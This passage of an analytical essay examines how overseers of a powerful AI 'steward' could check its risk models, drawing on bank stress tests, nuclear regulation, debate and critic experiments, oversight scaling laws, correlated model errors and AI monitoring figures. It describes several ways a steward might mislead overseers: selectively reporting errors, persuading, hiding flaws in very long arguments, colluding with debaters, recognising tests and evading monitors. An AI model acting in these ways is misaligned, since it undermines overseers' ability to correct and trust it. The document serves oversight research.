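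Michael Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal, and he gave his reasons in a statement (Barr, 2025). He expected banks to buy assets whose risks the published models underestimate, and to use temporary hedges to make themselves look safer on the day of the test. Since the same assets would attract every bank, the whole system might become exposed to the same losses. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and manage their risks with the Fed's, leaving nobody with a different view. And the Fed could not undo the disclosure if it turned out to be a mistake.

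Barr also warned of a "one-way ratchet", which can bias a model even if every comment on it is true. Suppose a model contains ten errors. Five make the banks' requirements too high by $1 billion each, and five make them too low by the same amount, so the total is right. The banks find all ten but report only the five that cost them money. If the Fed corrects those, each correction is right, but the total is now $5 billion too low. A steward commenting on its overseers' model could bias it in the same way by reporting only the errors it wants corrected.

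The dispute also concerned the models themselves. Barr calculated that three of the revised models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its model of bank income to offset most of this increase, but that model would rely on banks' own estimates of some of their income and expenses. Barr thought this would encourage banks to make more optimistic estimates, and noted that it conflicted with the Fed's principle of modelling independently.

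In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider the public's comments first. Barr took this as evidence that consultation was already making the test stagnate (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, 2026). The board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). The Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on any important changes to its models, and from 2028 it will average two years of results. It expects this to halve the year-to-year variation in requirements without materially changing the total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*).

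It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models. OFHEO's failure supports Barr's concern that they will, as he argued in an earlier dissent, *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (2025), but OFHEO was also much weaker than the Fed. He suggested in the same dissent that the Fed could compromise by no longer using the stress test to set requirements, which would leave it free to change the test quickly, and by raising other requirements to make up the difference. According to Banking Dive, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, replied that this would abandon the move towards transparency.

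Keeping their model secret would protect overseers less against an AI steward than it protects the Fed against banks. A steward that had seen enough of the overseers' decisions might work out roughly what the model was, while the public still could not check it for mistakes. Publishing the model would then reveal little that the steward did not already know. But corrections would still tend to favour the steward, because they depend on who has the skill and motive to find errors. Overseers would have to pay somebody to look for errors that make the steward appear too safe.

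### Checking a reactor designer's calculations

Nuclear regulators have gone furthest in building their own models. Before a reactor can operate in the United States, its owner must show that the fuel would stay cool enough if a large pipe broke and water escaped from the core. Among other requirements, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 1,204°C. The owner shows this with a computer program that divides the cooling system into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat would move between them after the break.

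The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks selected results with confirmatory calculations. Its staff build their own computer model of the plant from its design data and simulate the same accident in TRACE, the NRC's own program. The company remains responsible for proving that the reactor is safe.

Suppose the company calculates a peak temperature of 1,050°C and the NRC gets 1,130°C. Both are below the limit, but the 80-degree gap needs an explanation. The NRC staff can change one assumption at a time until the results agree. If nearly all of the gap disappears when they assume that emergency water reaches the core ten seconds earlier, they know to ask the company about that timing, and an experiment might show who is right. A supervisor that only read the company's report might never learn that the result depended on when the water arrives.

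The NRC has all four parts of independence, but much of its success comes from its data, because experiments can show that both programs are wrong. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor. Computer programs had predicted that the cooling water would reach the core, but most of it escaped through the break. The model was too small to show what would happen in a full-sized reactor, but the tests showed that regulators could not rely on the programs.

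The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, responded with rules that required cautious assumptions. For example, companies had to assume that the fuel would produce 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. Like the floor for banks, this rule limited how much a company could gain from an optimistic model. The NRC relaxed the rules only in 1988, after years of larger experiments had provided good enough data. It then began to accept more realistic calculations if companies also allowed for the uncertainty in them.

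Confirmatory calculations cover only the accidents that somebody thinks to calculate. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, used a 2002 assessment by a government earthquake panel to estimate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, more than twice the height the plant could withstand. The company commissioned more research instead of building defences, and gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of similar height caused three meltdowns. Government scientists had recognized the danger, but the nuclear regulator did not turn their assessment into a requirement, a failure that better software for simulating broken pipes would not have prevented.

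### What carries over to an AI steward

These supervisors had two advantages that an AI steward's overseers might lack. First, they could hire people about as able as those they supervised, since economists move between ministries and fiscal councils, and engineers between reactor companies and regulators. Second, they could check results fairly soon. Fiscal councils could check a three-year budget forecast after three years, and Behn and colleagues could compare estimates with actual defaults on tens of thousands of loans within a few years. Engineers can also test theories of nuclear cooling on a rig, but nobody can run such a test for the permanent loss of human control.

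If overseers can't model the world about as well as the steward, their own staff and models lose much of their value. The staff could still rerun a steward's calculation and find the assumption that matters, as the NRC does, but they might not be able to tell whether that assumption is reasonable. Even good staff may share the steward's blind spots, as the OBR shared other forecasters' optimism about productivity. Data that overseers collect themselves remain useful for whatever people can observe directly, such as whether engineers kept a power station running for a week without AI.

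Simple minimum requirements hold up best, because they need neither a better model than the steward's nor a record of past disasters. Overseers could require that people be able to run at least half of all essential systems unaided, however small a risk the steward estimates. In the earlier example, overseers would have suspended their steward at a 5% risk but kept it after its presentation lowered their estimate to 3.8%. If people could run only 30% of essential systems unaided, this rule would have been breached both before and after the presentation. Such a rule sometimes wastes money on skills that nobody will need, and choosing the minimum still takes some theory of what could go wrong. Overseers must also measure the share themselves and keep the steward from changing the minimum, since it could offer a plausible reason every year to lower it.

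Chile's method can also still work if the question is narrow enough. People who couldn't follow a steward's plan for the economy might still be able to estimate how long a city needs to restore its water supply by hand. They could then require the steward to use their estimate in all its plans. The method would not help with questions that only the steward can answer.

The comparison between German banks may be the most useful idea for overseers who can't wait for results. Researchers compared banks' estimates of the same risk and found that they were 22–29% lower when they affected the bank's capital. They could find this without waiting for any borrower to default. Overseers could similarly ask a steward to assess similar regions, some where a bad assessment would reduce its authority and some where it would not. A systematic difference would be a warning even if nobody knew the true risk.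 But a steward that recognized the test could understate the risk equally everywhere. The German researchers could compare 45 banks, many of which lent to the same companies, whereas overseers with a single steward would have no other estimates to check against its own unless they also consulted other AI systems.

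## Other AI systems as independent modellers

Overseers who can't match a steward's ability might get help from other AI systems. A system from another developer could rerun the steward's calculations, look for causes that the steward left out and produce a rival forecast. It could supply two of the four things a supervisor needs, models and expert staff, but overseers would still have to collect their own data and keep the authority to act.

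Overseers who can't tell whether the steward is right may also be unable to tell whether another AI system criticizing it is right. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to set AI systems against each other so that a weaker judge can use the stronger systems' knowledge.

### Debate, consultancy and the single critic

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which answer is right. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a debater would do best by telling the truth.

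In consultancy, one system argues alone for one answer, and in some versions the judge can ask it questions. A steward that explains an alarm to a committee acts as a consultant. Using a single independent critic instead of a full debate takes fewer resources. The critic checks another system's answer once and reports to the judge.

Model persuasion exploits the fact that people can judge explanations they could not have invented, and a critic could help by offering them a rival explanation. In the earlier example of the maintenance programme, a critic might point out that the steward had run it mainly in rich regions with new equipment. But the same theory predicts that two rival persuaders may cancel each other out, so experiments are needed to find out whether a critic brings judges closer to the truth.

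### People and weaker AI systems as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran such experiments with 507 people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose the statement they believed. In the debate condition, they then read an argument between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, so Carro and colleagues could see whether debate corrected mistakes.

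Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. The change was therefore about 19 points better with debate. But the debate group started ten points lower and finished only nine points ahead, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, chance could easily produce a final gap of that size.

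Combining several people's judgments worked even better. When Carro and colleagues let small groups vote after reading the debate and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the members discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Weaker AI judges gained much less. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this might be due to chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the AI judges had probably been trained on the relevant facts, so debate gave them little new information but could still lead them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

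These results favour keeping people as judges, but the questions were fairly easy. Participants had to learn an unfamiliar fact but didn't have to follow a long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have outside experts check them.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied harder problems. A strong model proposed and defended an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In the consultancy condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The score in the table gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through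 the problem for itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
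| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized what the two sides had written instead of checking it. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, we can't tell from this experiment whether either would be enough alone. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

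The benefit came mostly from catching wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This would matter to overseers because believing a false explanation from a steward could do lasting damage. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. The size of the gain did depend on the judge's instructions, and in the first pairing a simpler prompt reduced it from 14 points to 7.3.

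Overseers could apply both conditions when choosing a critic. Their staff could test critics with planted errors, as suggested earlier for human reviewers. They could also check whether their own reviewers followed up the critic's objections or merely recorded the disagreement. Neither check would show how well a critic catches mistakes that the staff could never have thought of, which are the ones overseers most need help with.

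### How oversight fares as the gap in ability grows

A critic that can help against today's models might fail against a steward far more capable than itself. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how fast such oversight weakens. They had language models play games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated both sides with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer's rating at the game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

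P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. From the fitted trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

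| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. A judge in Debate would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. More encouragingly, debaters with greater general ability did not win more often, while more able judges did better. In the backdoor game, the trend favoured the opponent, mainly because stronger models more often wrote sabotaged programs that worked.

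These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. The chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose an opponent is 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. If the game is otherwise even, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed only 6% of the time, because each step has a 24% chance. But if the task favours overseers by 600 points, a single step succeeds 76% of the time and two steps succeed 83% of the time. Adding intermediate checkers therefore helps when a mistake is easier to find than to hide, but can otherwise lower the chance of success.

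Oversight of a steward would also have to succeed every time, so even a small chance of failure each time would add up over the years. Engels and colleagues caution that their games are simple and that the models were only role-playing deception, as instructed. Their figures are therefore more reliable as evidence that a large capability gap makes oversight harder than as an estimate of how often oversight would fail.

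### Arguments too long to check

A debater can also defend a false claim by breaking it into so many parts that nobody can find the faulty one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes and very hard to factor. Suppose a debater claims that the number is prime and divides this into a million smaller claims, each stating that the number has no factor within a certain range. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know that at least one of the smaller claims is false. But to identify a false one, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which could take impractically long.

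A steward's case that a country is safe might have the same form, with thousands of claims about power stations, supply chains and emergency plans. A critic might have good evidence that the conclusion is wrong, such as repeated failures in drills, and still be unable to say which claim is false. Overseers who rejected an argument only when shown a specific error would then accept the steward's case.

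Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the second debater gives a probability that each smaller claim in an argument is true, and doesn't have to locate the flaw. The first debater has to show that those probabilities are wrong. The honest side therefore needs to solve fewer impossible problems. The result applies to an idealized game, and overseers don't yet have comparable protection in practice. A simpler precaution is to put the burden of complexity on the steward, by giving no weight to any argument that nobody can check in the time available.

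### Experiments with an answer key

Like the experiments on eliciting latent knowledge, all of these used questions whose answers the researchers knew, which is how they could tell that debate had made some judges less accurate. For example, in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating strategies by keeping those that won most often. In one set of runs, the strategies that persuaded the judge more also led it to more correct answers. This result favours debate, but the researchers could establish it only because they had the correct answers to their questions, which were about short stories. Towards the end of another run, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument.

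After a debate about a long-run risk, overseers could tell whether they had changed their minds, but not whether their new views were more accurate. A critic warning of a distant catastrophe also could not give the judge the kind of evidence available in the programming task, where a critic could offer an input on which the program failed and the judge could work through it.

Critics would still be useful for the parts of a long-run argument that people can check now. A critic might point out that the steward had left out the regions where drills failed, or that its forecast depended on one unstated assumption about how quickly people relearn old skills. Overseers could then look up the drill results for those regions and test the assumption.

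### What ten similar models are worth

Overseers could ask many AI systems for an estimate and average the answers, instead of asking the systems to argue. This works well when the systems' errors are unrelated, because the errors partly cancel out. It works much less well when the errors are correlated, meaning that the systems tend to err in the same direction on the same cases.

Suppose *n* models estimate the same quantity. Each is right on average, its error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors includes *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the average:

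V = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging ten models cuts the variance to 0.1σ². If ρ is 0.6, averaging ten models cuts it only to 0.64σ², which is worse than the 0.5σ² from two independent models. Adding more models could never reduce the variance below 0.6σ², because averaging removes only the part of the error that the models do not share.

Correlated errors also make the average look more reliable than it is. Suppose ten models estimate how many hours people would need to restore a city's water supply by hand, and each is typically off by 10 hours. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average is typically off by 8 hours. But an overseer can see only how much the models differ from each other, which does not reveal the error they share. An overseer who worked from this spread and assumed the errors were independent would expect the average to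 be off by only 2 hours.

The same problem affects a second opinion on a warning. Suppose the steward and a second system each fail to recognize 10% of real dangers. Both would miss 1% of dangers if their failures were independent, but 6.4% if their failures had a correlation of 0.6. The second system would still be worth having, but its agreement that a region is safe would be much weaker evidence than overseers might suppose.

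### How similar language models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models make the same mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

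Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they erred independently and chose at random among the wrong options, they would give the same answer about 81.3% of the time. If they instead give the same answer 91% of the time, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.52. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones 1. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

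Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Overseers would naturally choose the most capable systems available to check a steward, but those might be the ones most likely to share its errors.

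Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges favour models that resemble them. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from another company's Llama model. When the same questions had multiple-choice options, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, this preference remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. So a critic that resembled the steward would probably accept its answers too readily.

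*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) later found the same pattern in two sets of models, one of 349 and one of 71. Pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate or they had features in common. Shared errors may have causes other than a common developer. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

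In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the majority vote missed correct answers that some models had given. Overseers facing a long-run question would be worse off than this comparison suggests, because they wouldn't know which model to follow.

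Similar errors may be especially harmful when models consult each other. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that receives answers from an outside source. The model adopts the source's mistakes at a rate equal to the source's error rate multiplied by the average chance that the model accepts one of its wrong answers. That chance is higher for wrong answers the model already found plausible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, but the first makes mistakes that resemble the model's own and the second makes unfamiliar ones. If the model accepts 60% of the familiar mistakes and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, it adopts errors from the first adviser in 6% of cases and from the second in 1%.

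None of these studies measured ρ for forecasts of long-run risk. Most used multiple-choice questions, where several models may pick the same wrong option because somebody wrote it to be tempting. Overseers could measure the correlation on numerical forecasts that people can check within a year or two, but they would have to assume it was similar for questions about the next fifty years. It might well be higher for those questions, since the models would have learned from the same small set of theories and past cases.

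### Making the errors less alike

Overseers could start by using systems from different developers. This removes some obvious causes of shared mistakes, but it is not enough, because Goel and colleagues found the rising similarity between models from different developers too. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that changing a model's internal design may not help much. Models trained on much the same internet text may end up with the same misconceptions, whatever their design. If a steward wrote a large share of that text, newer models might learn its mistakes as well.

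Different data should do more to make other systems independent of the steward. Overseers could give one system only the measurements their own inspectors had collected and withhold the steward's reports and forecasts. They could also use different methods, such as a simulation of the power grid based on engineering equations, a statistical model of past blackouts and a panel of human forecasters who have repaired substations. The forecasters would have no obvious reason to repeat an error in the grid equations, though all three methods might miss a cause that nobody has ever seen.

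A less accurate source can be worth adding if its errors are different. Suppose overseers have one model with an error variance of 1. Averaging it with an equally accurate model whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first model's reduces the variance to 0.8. Averaging it instead with a human team whose variance is 1.5, but whose errors are unrelated, reduces it to (1 + 1.5)/4, or about 0.63. Overseers who always bought the most accurate system would miss this benefit. But if the human team's variance were above 3, a simple average would be worse than using the model alone.

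Carro and colleagues have some direct evidence that variety helps. They set up panels of AI judges, gave some of them false beliefs, and let them discuss a debate. In panels of seven different judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that may be due to chance. Judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority. In the panels of copies, those who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, and in the varied panels the reverse was true. But the judges in the varied panels ran on different models and had also been asked to adopt different personal backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Expanding the panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

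Different models could also fail together deliberately. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other. This would be a particular concern if the critic were a copy of the steward. In both of the 2026 debate studies, the opposing speakers were copies of one model. Using unrelated systems and preventing them from communicating outside the debate would make cooperation harder, but systems with similar aims might still give similar answers.

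### An index that a company's own model rates

Anthropic already publishes an indicator that depends on the AI system it measures. Its index, released in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. This matters for the risk of losing control of AI because people may find it harder to understand and correct systems that earlier AI systems built. Anthropic had argued in *When AI builds itself* that public tests of a model's abilities can't reveal how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

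The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

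IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic obtained these figures. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI systems did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Anthropic therefore depends on Claude both to find out what Claude did and to rate how automated the work was.

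Anthropic used Claude to review far more work than people easily could have. The company had earlier relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the small sample, the question wording and the difficulty people have in estimating such things accurately. An index based on records of thousands of tasks avoids some of these problems, but it could be distorted by Claude's errors instead of the staff's.

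Small differences in judgment could change the result a lot. At least 64% of the work was at level 3, just below the level that counts as leading. A more lenient rater that moved one in ten of those tasks up a level would raise the index from 26% to more than 32%. The ratings could also be biased downwards, and Anthropic might welcome a high figure as proof of Claude's ability or a low one as proof that people are still in charge. There is no evidence that Claude slanted the ratings. Goel and colleagues' finding that judges favour similar models is some reason for concern, but they studied whether answers were correct, not who had led a piece of work.

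Anthropic's monitoring figures raise a similar question. Raj reports that an automated monitor checked every action by the company's research agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. That low rate might mean the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or that the monitor missed most of what they tried. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached human reviewers. To find out which explanation is right, somebody would have to plant dangerous actions and see how many the monitors caught, or have people read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

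Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to systems and data similar to its employees'. The evaluators could have people and another developer's model rate the same sample of tasks that Claude rates. These raters would need the original records. If they saw only Claude's account of each task, they would miss whatever Claude had left out, and their ratings could match Claude's for that reason alone.

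## Acting when the models disagree

Independent modellers may estimate a much higher risk than the steward does. Even if nobody can settle who is right, the overseers have to decide what to do. A second estimate is worth getting only if it could change that decision.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a steward proposes to take over the running of a country's ports. It puts the risk of a disaster at 1%, and independent modellers put it at 11%. A disaster would cost 100 units. The overseers can go ahead now or delay for a year of checks, which costs 2 units and averts half of the disasters. If the risk is *p*, going ahead has an expected cost of 100*p* and delaying has one of 2 + 50*p*. Delay is better when

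100*p* > 2 + 50*p*, which means *p* > 4%

If the overseers give the steward's estimate a weight of *w*, their own estimate is *w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 11%. This is above 4% whenever *w* is below 70%.

| | Cost if the risk is 1% | Cost if the risk is 11% | Cost with equal weights (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Delay | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

The overseers would go ahead if they had only the steward's estimate and believed it. If they give the two estimates equal weight, they will delay, which saves one unit on average. If the modellers had put the risk at 3%, no weighting could have brought the overseers' estimate up to the 4% needed to justify delay, so the second estimate would have been worth nothing. The overseers have to decide whether to commission the second estimate before they know what it will be. If they expect a one in four chance of 11% and otherwise 1%, commissioning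 it is worth a quarter of a unit.

The quality of the checks made during a delay matters as much as the risk estimates. A year spent rereading the steward's own reports might avert no disasters. If a delay averted only a quarter of them, it would be justified only at a risk above 8%, so overseers who gave the estimates equal weight should go ahead.

### Averaging the models

The simplest way to decide is to average the models, giving more weight to the ones people trust more. Insurers often do this with hurricane models. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* describes a firm that combines 13 models of how often hurricanes hit the US coast. Some contradict each other about whether the Atlantic will return to a quieter phase. Their past accuracy gives little basis for choosing between them, because the standard database has only about 300 storms, of which about 100 were major. Britain's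 regulator expects insurers to fail at most once in 200 years, but there are at most 120 years of usable data. Experts also disagree about how to score a model's accuracy, and different scoring rules can produce very different weights. The paper concludes that an average is a reliable guide only when the uncertainty is small, there are enough data for scoring, and different scoring rules give similar results.

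A dispute with a steward about a rare disaster would probably meet none of these conditions. Suppose the overseers start with equal weights and update them after each comparable step. Eight steps without a disaster would raise the steward's weight to just over 70%, and the overseers would stop delaying. But if the independent modellers were right, the chance of eight steps without a disaster would be 39%.

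An average also hides how far apart the models are. Estimates of 5% and 7% average to 6%, just as 1% and 11% do, but in the first case the overseers should delay regardless of which model is right. As in the earlier two-model example, a steward could also get its way by persuasion alone, even if it could have [argued just as convincingly](#) for a dangerous step.

### Acting on the most pessimistic credible model

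Overseers can make persuasion harder by acting on the most pessimistic model they consider credible. Decision theorists call this rule maximin, because it picks the action whose worst expected result is best. In the example, the worst expected loss is 11 units for going ahead and 7.5 for delaying, so the overseers delay. To change that decision, the steward would have to convince them that the rival model was not credible at all. Making them more confident in the steward's own model would not be enough.

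This caution can be expensive. In an example from *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley 2024), an insurer that wants at most a 0.2% chance of ruin needs about $10 million in reserve if it takes three rival models seriously. A less cautious firm that uses only one of them needs $8 million.

Maximin also ignores how much an action costs if the optimists are right. Suppose the delay at the ports costs 4 units instead of 2. Its worst expected cost is then 9.5, still below the 11 expected without the delay, so maximin recommends it. But delaying would save only 1.5 units if the modellers were right and would waste 3.5 if the steward were right. Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible gap in expected cost between the chosen action and the best one, therefore favours going ahead without the delay. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021)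 has an example in which the two rules also favour different policies.

A more basic objection to maximin is that it gives the most pessimistic modeller a veto. Anyone who could get a model with a 50% risk onto the list could stop almost anything. Bradley thinks decision theory has neglected the question of which estimates to include. He proposes that scientists say how confident they are in wider and narrower ranges, and that decision-makers demand more confidence when more is at stake. For example, scientists might be moderately confident that the risk at the ports is between 1% and 3%, and highly confident only that it is between 0.5% and 11%. If a trial at one small port reduced all the costs by the same proportion, delay would still be better only if the risk were above 4%. Overseers could use the narrow range for the trial and go ahead, but use the wide range for the whole country and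 delay.

Someone must still decide which models to include. Overseers could require that each model fit the known results of drills and come with an advance statement of what evidence would lower its risk estimate. They should hold the steward's warnings to the same standard, because a steward can exploit pessimism too. If it got them to accept a model in which delaying carried a 20% risk of disaster even after the checks, the worst expected loss from delay would rise to 22 units, and maximin would favor going ahead.

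Even a long list of credible models may leave out the true one. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) extends the worst-case approach to allow for this by treating every model on the list as a simplification.

### Looking for a better plan

Both of these rules are for choosing between existing plans. Robust decision making uses the disagreement to improve the plans. According to *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025), the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts simulate a plan under a wide range of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. People don't have to agree on how likely those conditions are.

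Suppose the overseers want to keep the expected cost below 6 units under both models. If the modellers are right, going ahead has an expected cost of 11 and delaying has one of 7.5, so both plans exceed the limit. Most of the damage comes from ports standing idle after a failure. For one more unit, the overseers could also keep crews who can work the cranes by hand, which would halve the damage from any disaster. The expected cost of delaying with crews is 3 + 25*p*, or 3.25 units if the steward is right and 5.75 if the modellers are. Both figures are below 6, so the overseers can adopt this plan without settling the dispute.

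A related method, robust satisficing, sets an acceptable loss and selects the plan that can tolerate the largest errors in the estimates without exceeding it. *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic* (Van den End and Ben-Haim, 2021) recommends it over robust control, which guards against the worst case. If the overseers can accept an expected loss of 8 units, going ahead stays within that limit up to a risk of 8% and simple delay up to 12%, so delay leaves more room for error. If they can accept only 3 units, going ahead leaves more room, because it stays within the limit up to 3% and delay only up to 2%. The preferred plan therefore depends on a limit that the overseers must choose, preferably before they know which plan it favours.

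### What it is worth to keep an option open

So far the overseers have compared expected losses without asking whether they could reverse their decision later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that nobody can undo, such as developing a wilderness. Someone who preserves the wilderness now can still develop it later, after learning more.

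Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the theory with two periods. Applied to a steward, let *B*₁ be the later benefit if it has permanent control of some function, and *B*₀ the later benefit if people keep control. The option value of waiting is

E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

The first term is the average result if the overseers learn which choice is better before they make it. The second is the average result if they have to choose using only the averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the overseers disliking risk.

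Suppose the function is the power grid. Giving the steward permanent control would bring 2 units of benefit over the next five years. After that, it would bring 10 more if the steward's model is right, or a loss of 20 if the critics' model is right. Keeping people in control brings 0. The overseers give the steward's model a 70% chance of being right, so acting now is worth 2 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 3 units. If they wait and learn the truth within five years, they hand over the grid only if the steward's model was right, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Without the first five years' benefit, acting now is worth 1 unit, so the option value of waiting is 7 − 1 = 6, much more than the 2 units they give up.

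| What the overseers learn in five years | Value of waiting | Value of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is right | 7 | 3 |
| A test result that is right 80% of the time | 4.4 | 3 |
| A test result that is right 60% of the time | 1.8 | 3 |
| Nothing | 1 | 3 |

Waiting therefore makes sense only if the overseers expect to learn enough from it, as Fisher emphasizes. This seriously weakens the case for waiting in disputes about [lock-in](#), where they might learn very little from decades of watching.

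Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD notes in its account of option value that both a policy's costs and the benefits it gives up can be irreversible. If waiting delays a cure that a steward would have found, the people who die of the disease in the meantime are a permanent loss.

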